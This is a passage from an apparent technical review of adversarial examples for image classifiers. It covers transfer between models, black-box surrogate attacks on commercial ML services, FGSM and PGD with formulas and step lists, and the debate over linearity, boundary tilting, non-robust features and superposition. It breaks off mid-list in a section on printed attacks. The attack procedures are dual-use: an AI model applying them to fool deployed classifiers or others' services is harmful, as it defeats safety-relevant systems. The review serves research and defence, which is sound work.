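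| Images altered to fool | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
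| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| None (original images) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Transfer rates ranged from 2% to 87%, and the rate between two classifiers could depend heavily on which one the images were built on. Images built on the linear classifier with medium decay fooled the one with weak decay 87.1% of the time. In the other direction the rate was 11.7%, barely above the target's 10% error rate on the original images. The linear classifier with strong decay misclassified 21.1% of the images built on the 100-unit network and 21.2% of the originals, so that attack did not transfer at all.

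The size of the perturbation also varied from row to row, because each model required a different amount of distortion before it failed completely. The classifier with strong decay required the most, and the images built on it transferred well to every other model. Distortion size therefore probably explains some of the difference in transfer between models. But size alone does not explain the errors, since Gaussian noise of 0.1 caused none in either network with hidden layers.

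Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether the attack depended on shared training data. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third on the other, and built adversarial examples from the test images. Only 5.1% to 8.2% of the examples transferred between networks trained on different halves. The rates between the two networks trained on the same half were 6.25% and 26.2%. The networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images.

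When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction, transfer rose sharply, to 22% to 50% between networks trained on different halves of the data and 96% to 98% between networks trained on the same half. Random noise of the same size caused less than 3% errors. Perturbations in the same direction could therefore fool networks trained on other images, but the smallest one that fooled the original network was usually too small to fool the others.

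### Minimum distance and maximum confidence

This difference comes from what each attack optimises. Szegedy and colleagues looked for a minimum-distance example, which alters the image just enough to change the classifier's answer, whereas Biggio and colleagues used the whole permitted change to make the classifier as sure as possible of the wrong answer, producing a maximum-confidence example.

The two-pixel cat shows why this affects transfer. Its classifier has weights (2, −3) and gives the picture (0.7, 0.3) a score of 0.5. A negative score means "dog". The shortest route to the boundary has an L2 length of 0.14 and ends at about (0.62, 0.42), where the score is zero. Any further step in that direction changes the classification. A second classifier with slightly different weights, (2.2, −2.8), gives that boundary point a score of 0.21, which is still clearly "cat". But if the attacker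 may move the original picture by 0.3 in the same direction, it becomes about (0.53, 0.55). The first classifier then scores it −0.58 and the second −0.37, so both classify it as "dog".

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) says it was already widely acknowledged that higher-confidence attacks transfer better, and notes that they need larger changes. Biggio and Roli go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They consider small perturbations suitable for studying a model's sensitivity, but think a security test should assume that an attacker will use all the freedom available. They recommend plotting how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows.

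For a white-box attack, the two approaches are more similar than this suggests. If a researcher knows the smallest successful perturbation for each image, counting how many fall below each limit gives the same curve. The difference matters more when the attacker cannot inspect the target or when the defender can change the threshold.

### Attacking a model through its answers

Graham-Cumming's "evil" spam filter of 2004 had already learned from the target's decisions. Doing the same with images is harder, because a good surrogate normally needs a large set of labelled examples. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) reduced this requirement to about a hundred images and the ability to query the target. Their attacker sees only the label the target gives each submitted image.

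The attacker starts with a small set $S_0$ of suitable images, gets the target to label them, and trains a surrogate $F$ on the answers. To obtain more images, the attacker uses the surrogate's own gradient:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{\,x + \lambda \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)) : x \in S_\rho\,\} \cup S_\rho$$

$O(x)$ is the label from the target, and $F_{O(x)}$ is the surrogate's output for that class. The attacker shifts each pixel by $\lambda$, for example 0.1, in the direction that raises this output, then sends the new images to the target for labelling, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The training set doubles every round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker queries the target where the surrogate's output changes fastest because those images give the most information about the target's decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise as queries,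 the surrogate failed to learn.

They tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks for its users. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and after 36 hours the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy whose design and weights they could not see. Their surrogate started from 150 other MNIST images and reached 81% accuracy. When they altered 10,000 test digits with a one-step gradient attack on the surrogate, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them. A second surrogate, which started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67% accurate, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. The surrogate didn't have to be accurate, as long as its gradients pointed in directions that also increased the target's error.

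These perturbations were much larger than those of Szegedy and colleagues. Each pixel could change by 0.3, or about 76 brightness levels, so the distortion could be up to five times the 0.06 in the earlier MNIST tests. Papernot and colleagues judged that people could still recognise the digits, but the change was visible.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), a follow-up, extended the attack to services run by Amazon and Google, neither of which claimed to use only neural networks. Papernot and colleagues report that, after 800 queries, the Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and the Google model 88.94%. Both attacks used logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, as the surrogate. Amazon's documentation revealed that its model was also a form of logistic regression, which makes the high figure for Amazon less surprising.

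Papernot and colleagues had trained all the remote models through their own accounts, on MNIST. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes the Google service in this test, which customers were meant to train on their own data, from Google Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. Papernot's experiments showed that hiding a model's weights does not protect it, but not that the attack would work on a company's own large image classifier. On a harder task, classifying 43 kinds of German road sign, the researchers trained the target themselves, and the transfer rate was 64% to 69%. The attack also got past some defences that hid the target's gradients, because it used the surrogate's gradients instead.

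Papernot and colleagues presented their attack as the first practical one of this kind by someone with no knowledge of the model or its training data. Biggio and Roli reply that it essentially used the surrogate idea from their 2013 paper. The 2013 attack did train a surrogate on labels from the target, but it assumed that the attacker knew the type of classifier and could collect samples from the same source as the training data. Papernot and colleagues removed the first assumption, greatly weakened the second, and generated queries in a new way.

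### Transfer after 2016

Goodfellow wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that attackers who cannot query the target have to rely partly on luck. They can improve their chances by attacking several surrogates at once, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Goodfellow cites a 2016 experiment in which adversarial examples built on four ImageNet networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth network to between 0% and 6%. The average distortion was about 17 brightness levels, roughly ten times that of the "ostrich" photographs. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that transfer keeps improving as surrogates are added, and reported success rates above 90% even against proprietary models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

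With a single surrogate, transfer is still uneven. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. A basic attack that took ten small gradient steps on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fooled that network 99.6% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer only 7.5%. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 less often (49.2%), but VGG-16 and the transformer more often (54.6% and 11.9%). An attack can thus fit its surrogate so closely that it transfers less well. Newer methods reduce this problem, for example by averaging gradients over nearby images, and one of the strongest fooled VGG-16 84.6% of the time and the transformer 46.3%.

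Average transfer rates can also make a model look safer than it is. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces and tested whether attacks built on one fooled another, for all 3,540 ordered pairs. On average, the attacks transferred 7.21% of the time with one method and 19.52% with another. Transfer was higher when the two detectors shared a network design, training data or pretraining (earlier training on a different task). The researchers also counted how many images were vulnerable to either method when the attack could be built on any other detector, excluding those with the target's exact design or its full set of manipulated training images. The average success rate was then 64.48%. This is the rate for an attacker who can try many versions of an image, or who happens to choose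 the right one.

### Who discovered adversarial examples

Biggio and colleagues published their paper in 2013, before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues appeared online late that year. Biggio and Roli's timeline dates the papers by conference publication, which makes the gap look longer. Goodfellow, a co-author of the second paper, calls the discoveries concurrent and says his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. Biggio and Roli also describe a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises. In the 2025 lecture, Biggio put it slightly more strongly, saying that the deep-learning researchers had "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples. Neither Goodfellow nor Biggio and Roli suggest that either group took the idea from the other.

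Dalvi, Lowd and their colleagues had evaded spam classifiers years before Biggio's and Szegedy's groups published their attacks. Biggio and colleagues were the first to publish a gradient attack on nonlinear classifiers, with repeated steps, projection and a maximum-confidence goal. Szegedy and colleagues showed that almost invisible changes could make deep networks misclassify ordinary photographs, and that some of these changes also worked on networks with other designs and other training data. Their paper also introduced the term "adversarial example", which Goodfellow says he coined while helping to write it.

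Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing transfer, but the surrogate attacks on PDF detectors were an earlier example, though only between classifiers of the same type. Biggio and Roli say that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms, and a slide in the 2025 lecture labels the digit classifier as an SVM with an RBF kernel. But the 2013 paper describes that classifier as linear, and its evidence that the attack worked on nonlinear classifiers came from the PDF files.

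Biggio and Roli's larger complaint is that many later papers date the field from 2014 and rediscover what security researchers already knew. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey by other researchers, also says that recent work on deep networks seems unaware of the earlier research. For example, a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University discussed the paper by Szegedy and colleagues in November 2014. In slides later published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the presenter wondered what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers and wrote, "Someone should try this for a support vector machine," which Biggio and colleagues had done the year before.

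## The fast gradient sign method and the dispute over why it works

Szegedy and colleagues had to run an optimiser several times for each adversarial example. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient and one step. They based it on their theory that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If so, an attack that treats the network as linear should be enough to fool it. The attack worked and became a standard tool, but researchers still disagree about the theory.

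### One step along the signs of the gradient

The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss the most while changing no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$, which is an L-infinity limit:

$$\max_\delta \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i$$

For a deep network this is a hard problem, because the loss is a complicated curved function of the pixels. Close to the original image, though, a straight-line approximation may be good enough. If $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ is the input gradient, then

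$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker can't change the first term. The sum has a separate term for each pixel value, and the limit also applies to each value separately, so the attacker can choose every $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. If the slope $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\varepsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. Hence

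$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

and the approximation predicts that the loss will rise by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A pixel with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because under an L-infinity limit a change to one pixel uses up none of the allowance for the rest. Under an L2 limit it does, and the best step is then proportional to the gradient itself.

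The attack on the two-pixel cat was FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.15$. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.15 × (0.76 + 1.13) = 0.28. It rose a little more, by 0.36 (from 0.47 to 0.83), because the loss curves upwards. But for a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the limit raises the loss more than FGSM does.

The attack needs only one pass of backpropagation, while the earlier optimiser needed a new gradient at every iteration. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted speed partly because they hoped to train networks on adversarial examples, which requires a fresh supply throughout training. But FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, even when a smaller change would do, and it may still fail to change the network's answer.

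### How tiny changes add up

The argument for linearity starts with a linear score, $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds the weights and $x$ is the image. Adding $\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$ to the image raises the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. This equals $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. No pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the change in the score grows with $n$.

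A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, each value shifts the score by only 0.00007, but together they shift it by about 10.5. If the attacker chose the signs at random, each value would change by the same amount, but most of the shifts would cancel. The typical total would grow only with the square root of $n$, to 0.00007 × 388, or about 0.027, which is 388 times smaller.

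This also explains why random noise does so little harm, as Szegedy and colleagues had found, and why training on it gives little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise of up to 0.25 added to each pixel. The networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples made with FGSM perturbations of the same size, about as many as a network trained without noise.

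Goodfellow and colleagues argued that although deep networks are nonlinear, engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A rectified linear unit passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. Even with sigmoid units, whose curves flatten at both ends, engineers tune the weights so that the units mostly operate in the steep, almost straight middle.

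### The first tests

In the best-known result, Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled the altered image "gibbon". On the scale GoogLeNet uses for brightness, 0.007 is about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. The panda became the field's standard illustration, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses a panda to introduce the subject.

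The error rates come from smaller images:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

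A change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels, which anyone would notice. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 limit is not on the usual 0-to-1 scale, because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

The radial basis function network, the least linear of the four models, gives a confident answer only when the input is close to a pattern it has stored. It misclassified more than half of the altered digits, but its confidence in those wrong answers was close to zero, while its confidence on ordinary digits was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this result as support for their theory. They couldn't turn it into a practical defence, because the deeper radial basis function networks that resisted the attack did poorly even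 on their training data.

They also tested two popular ideas for making networks more robust. The first was to average several networks to remove their individual quirks, but an average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples built against the whole group. The second was to have a model also learn what real digits look like, but one such generative model misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples.

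### Several small steps

FGSM relies on slopes measured at the original image, and in a curved landscape the slopes change along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, a paper better known for its printed photographs, therefore split the attack into small steps. Their basic iterative method works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, $x_0 = x$.
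2. Compute the input gradient at the current image, and move each pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. If any value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, move it back to the limit. Keep all values between 0 and 255. This is called clipping.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\}$$

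Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to one brightness level. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which gives 10 steps for a limit of 8 levels and 20 for a limit of 16. Biggio and colleagues had already combined repeated gradient steps with projection in 2013. Kurakin and colleagues adapted this approach to an L-infinity limit, where projection is clipping, and to a large ImageNet network.

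The test used Inception v3 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even with a limit of 2 brightness levels, FGSM halved the share of images for which the network's first answer was right. Raising the limit to 32 hardly lowered accuracy further, and accuracy approached zero only near 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. At limits below 48, the basic iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM and left the pictures more intact, but higher limits did not make it more effective.

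On ImageNet, an attack that only raises the loss often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore added a targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. This version made the network misclassify most images even when the changes to each image were kept fairly small.

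Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random start. Their attack is known as projected gradient descent, or PGD, after the standard optimisation method, although here the attacker climbs the loss instead of descending it. *Torchattacks* (2020), which documents a software library of attacks, writes it as

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u_i \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

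$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\{x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\}$$

where $\Pi$ projects the image back into the permitted region. With an L-infinity limit, the only difference from the basic iterative method is the noise $u$.

A made-up loss function shows what each change can contribute. Suppose an image has two pixels, each of which can change by at most 0.15, and a perturbation $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ changes the loss by $\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 20\,\delta_1\delta_2$. At the original image both slopes are 1, so FGSM moves to (0.15, 0.15), which lowers the loss by 0.15. The basic iterative method with steps of 0.05 moves first to (0.05, 0.05), where both slopes are zero, so it stops after raising the loss by only 0.05. If PGD happens to start at (0.10, −0.05), the slopes are 2 and −1, and two steps take it to the corner (0.15, −0.15). The loss there is 0.45 higher than at the original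 image, the largest increase the limit allows. A start at (−0.05, 0.10) would lead to the opposite corner and the same increase.

Real networks seem to have many such corners. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as randomly chosen ones, but the final losses were all similar. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that a few isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist, but thought gradient methods would struggle to find them.

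The extra steps matter most against networks trained to resist attack. One such CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 8 brightness levels, classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM but only 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. On a similar MNIST network with a limit of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and the best of 20 random starts. Testing these networks with FGSM alone would have overestimated their robustness.

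### The evidence for the linear explanation

FGSM uses a linear approximation, and its frequent success is evidence that networks are close to linear, at least near ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved an MNIST image of a 4 steadily along the FGSM direction and recorded the network's ten class scores. The scores changed almost linearly with distance, and the network kept giving wrong answers over a wide range. On the linear account, adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of the tiny pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, so an attacker only needs to move an image far enough in roughly the right direction.

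Broad regions would also help to explain transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that fools one should fool the others, and they should tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by building adversarial examples on a maxout network and testing them on a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function network. When the maxout network and the second model were both wrong, they assigned the same wrong class 84.6% of the time for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis function network. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but did not account for all the shared mistakes.

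Experiments by Mądry and colleagues show that FGSM's linear approximation of the loss fails when $\varepsilon$ is large. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD. As $\varepsilon$ grows, successful perturbations align less with the original gradient, and some point partly against it.

### The boundary-tilting objection

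The most direct challenge came from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accepted that an aligned perturbation shifts the score in proportion to the number of pixels, but argued that the score itself grows at the same rate if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio between the two would then stay constant, so a bigger image would be no easier to attack.

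They checked this with linear SVMs that distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s, once at the normal 28 × 28 pixels and once with the digits enlarged to 200 × 200, which gives 51 times as many pixels. To make an SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both equal a root-mean-square change of 0.16 per pixel.

Which side is right about dimension depends on how strongly ordinary images correlate with the weights. In the example with 150,528 values, if the signs of the weights were unrelated to the picture, the score would typically be around 2, and a shift of 10.5 would be about five times as large. But a classifier learns weights that do correlate with its images, so its scores can be larger. Enlarging a digit adds pixels without adding detail, so the test shows that the number of pixels alone does not make a classifier vulnerable.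 It does not show what happens when larger images contain more information for a classifier to use.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows the gradient from an image in the black class therefore turns its right half grey and then white, and the image then really does belong to the other class. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples, but this problem is a counterexample because its classifier is perfectly linear and its images have 10,000 pixel values.

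Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between classes can be tilted so that it passes close to the images. Suppose each image has two features. The first is about +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is almost exactly 0 for every image. A classifier with the score $s = x_1$ separates the classes, and a cat at (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the boundary. A classifier with the score $s = x_1 + 10x_2$ gives the same answers on all ordinary images, since $x_2$ is nearly 0, but its boundary is tilted and passes within 0.1 of the cat. Moving the cat to (0.99, −0.1) makes the score negative, so the classifier answers "dog". Testing on ordinary images would never reveal the problem, because they hardly vary in the second feature. Tanay and Griffin calculated that if the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary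 from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, in which a classifier learns accidental details of its training data. For the classifier of 3s and 7s, they varied the strength of regularisation, a training penalty that discourages overfitting. With a strong penalty, the SVM's weights pointed about 4° away from the line joining the average 3 and the average 7, and an attack required a large, visible change that looked like the difference between the two digits. With a weak penalty, the angle was about 83°, and a faint change that looked like random noise could fool the SVM. It also made almost no errors on its training images but more on new ones. The noise resembled the panda's perturbation, so they proposed that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same tilt.

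They had tested only linear classifiers, and one of their results complicates the link with overfitting. When they rescaled each pixel before training, the SVM's error rate on new digits fell slightly, to 1.2%, even though its boundary tilted further. Overfitting also makes transfer hard to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues had already asked why classifiers that each overfit in their own way would agree on the same wrong answer.

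Kim, Seo and Jeon later took up the idea of tilting in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), where they conjectured that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes another explanation for adversarial examples, in which a training image stops influencing the boundary once the network classifies it correctly. This can leave the boundary very close to that image.

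### Predictive patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) disputed the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that adversarial examples are a flaw in the classifier. They argued that a perturbation may instead change patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the right answer. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

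They made this precise for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

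A useful feature that fails the second test is a non-robust feature.

Their main experiment used deliberately wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, and use a gradient attack to make the network assign the image to that class. On CIFAR-10 the L2 limit was 0.5, so the image looks almost unchanged.
3. Relabel the image with the wrong class. To a person, the whole training set now appears mislabelled.
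4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels only.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose each wrong class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every cat "deer". A network that learned from the visible shapes under this rule would call every cat in the test set a deer. The table gives the share of test images that each new network labelled correctly.

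| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong classes by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks were trained only on images that a person would consider mislabelled, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary images. This is evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation, since accidental details of the training set would not help with new images.

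In roughly the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to build a training set that kept mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on this set, without using any adversarial examples, produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack. Robustness therefore depends on the training data as well as the network and the training method. Non-robust features also explain why attacks built on one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features. In line with this, among five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most easily fooled by attacks built on the original network.

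### The replies

The journal Distill published several replies in August 2019, with the researchers' answers. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only features that provably resist small changes. With random wrong classes, it labelled 23.5% of the test images correctly, so leakage could account for a good part of the 63.3%. With the fixed rule, it labelled only 6.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that the 43.7% obtained with the fixed rule was more trustworthy evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

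*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without the perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it was 63.1% accurate, had it label the CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these unaltered images was 49.7% accurate on the test set. A network's mistakes contain information about that network, and a second network can learn from them, much as in distillation, a technique for training one model on another's answers. On this reading, the relabelling experiment copies one network's knowledge into another.

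Ilyas's group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this restated their own hypothesis. The second network can become accurate only if what it copies is useful on ordinary images. For example, a network that mislabels a horse on grass as a frog may have learned that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true.

Nakkiran (2019) gave the strongest counterexample in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which showed that some adversarial examples contain almost nothing that a new network can use. Nakkiran altered images to fool one network while ten others, trained in the same way, still classified them correctly. With an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels, these perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD perturbations.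 When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on the non-transferring examples labelled just 2.5% of the test images correctly, against 23.7% with PGD.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels. This is the kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin had proposed, but in a deep network.

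Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the data alone cause them. They had acknowledged in a footnote to the original paper that there could be other causes. They had argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their view that transfer comes from shared features.

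### Explanations since 2023

No single cause is generally accepted. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD, describes the linear account in its background section, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity, the geometry of decision boundaries and non-robust features side by side. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the non-robust features found by Ilyas and colleagues are really features. It proposed a stricter test, in which a feature counts as useful only if it remains useful under other training methods, and concluded that non-robust features fail it.

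Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from the way a network stores features. They start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A space with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. Each active feature then slightly activates the others. This interference is usually too weak to matter, but an attacker can make it add up by activating many features at once. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.05, activating every one of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target. The linear explanation relies on the same kind of sum, but over pixels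 instead of internal features.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 internal values and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, ResNet-18, they could test only this second effect, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a network's internal values down into separate features. These worked better on more robust versions of the network, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability and possibly the main one, but nobody yet knows how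 to control it in a real network to test this. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, likewise found that superposition was enough to make artificial networks vulnerable. They present it as an addition to the older explanations.

Mathematicians have also studied networks with random weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) extends earlier work showing that a single gradient step finds adversarial examples in random two-layer networks. Random networks have not memorised any labels or learned any predictive patterns, so neither overfitting nor non-robust features can explain why they are easy to fool. The cause must lie in their design and the high dimension of their input, which is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. Trained networks may be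 vulnerable for this reason as well as because of overfitting and non-robust features.

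## Printed images, eyeglasses and solid objects that fool classifiers

The image attacks described so far assume that the attacker can edit the file the classifier reads. If the classifier gets its images from a camera, the attacker can only change what is in front of the camera. The perturbation must then still work after the printer, the lighting, the lens and the sensor have altered it.

Printing, cameras, lighting, distance and viewing angle can each damage an adversarial perturbation. Printers cannot produce every colour a file can contain, and they reproduce many others inaccurately. Cameras add noise and blur, and lighting changes brightness and colour. An object covers fewer pixels from further away, so a fine pattern of light and dark dots averages out to grey. A change of angle stretches the pattern. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, measured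 the error from printing and scanning. When they edited image files of faces, an average change of 1.7 per pixel was enough to fool a face-recognition network, but printing and scanning such a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9.

### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues tested in 2016 whether ordinary adversarial examples would survive anyway. They did nothing to adapt the attacks to a camera. Their procedure was as follows:

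1. Alter ImageNet photographs with FGSM, the basic iterative method, or the targeted version that steps towards the least likely class.
2. Print originals and altered versions on an office printer, with a QR code in each corner of the sheet.
3. Photograph the sheet with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page.
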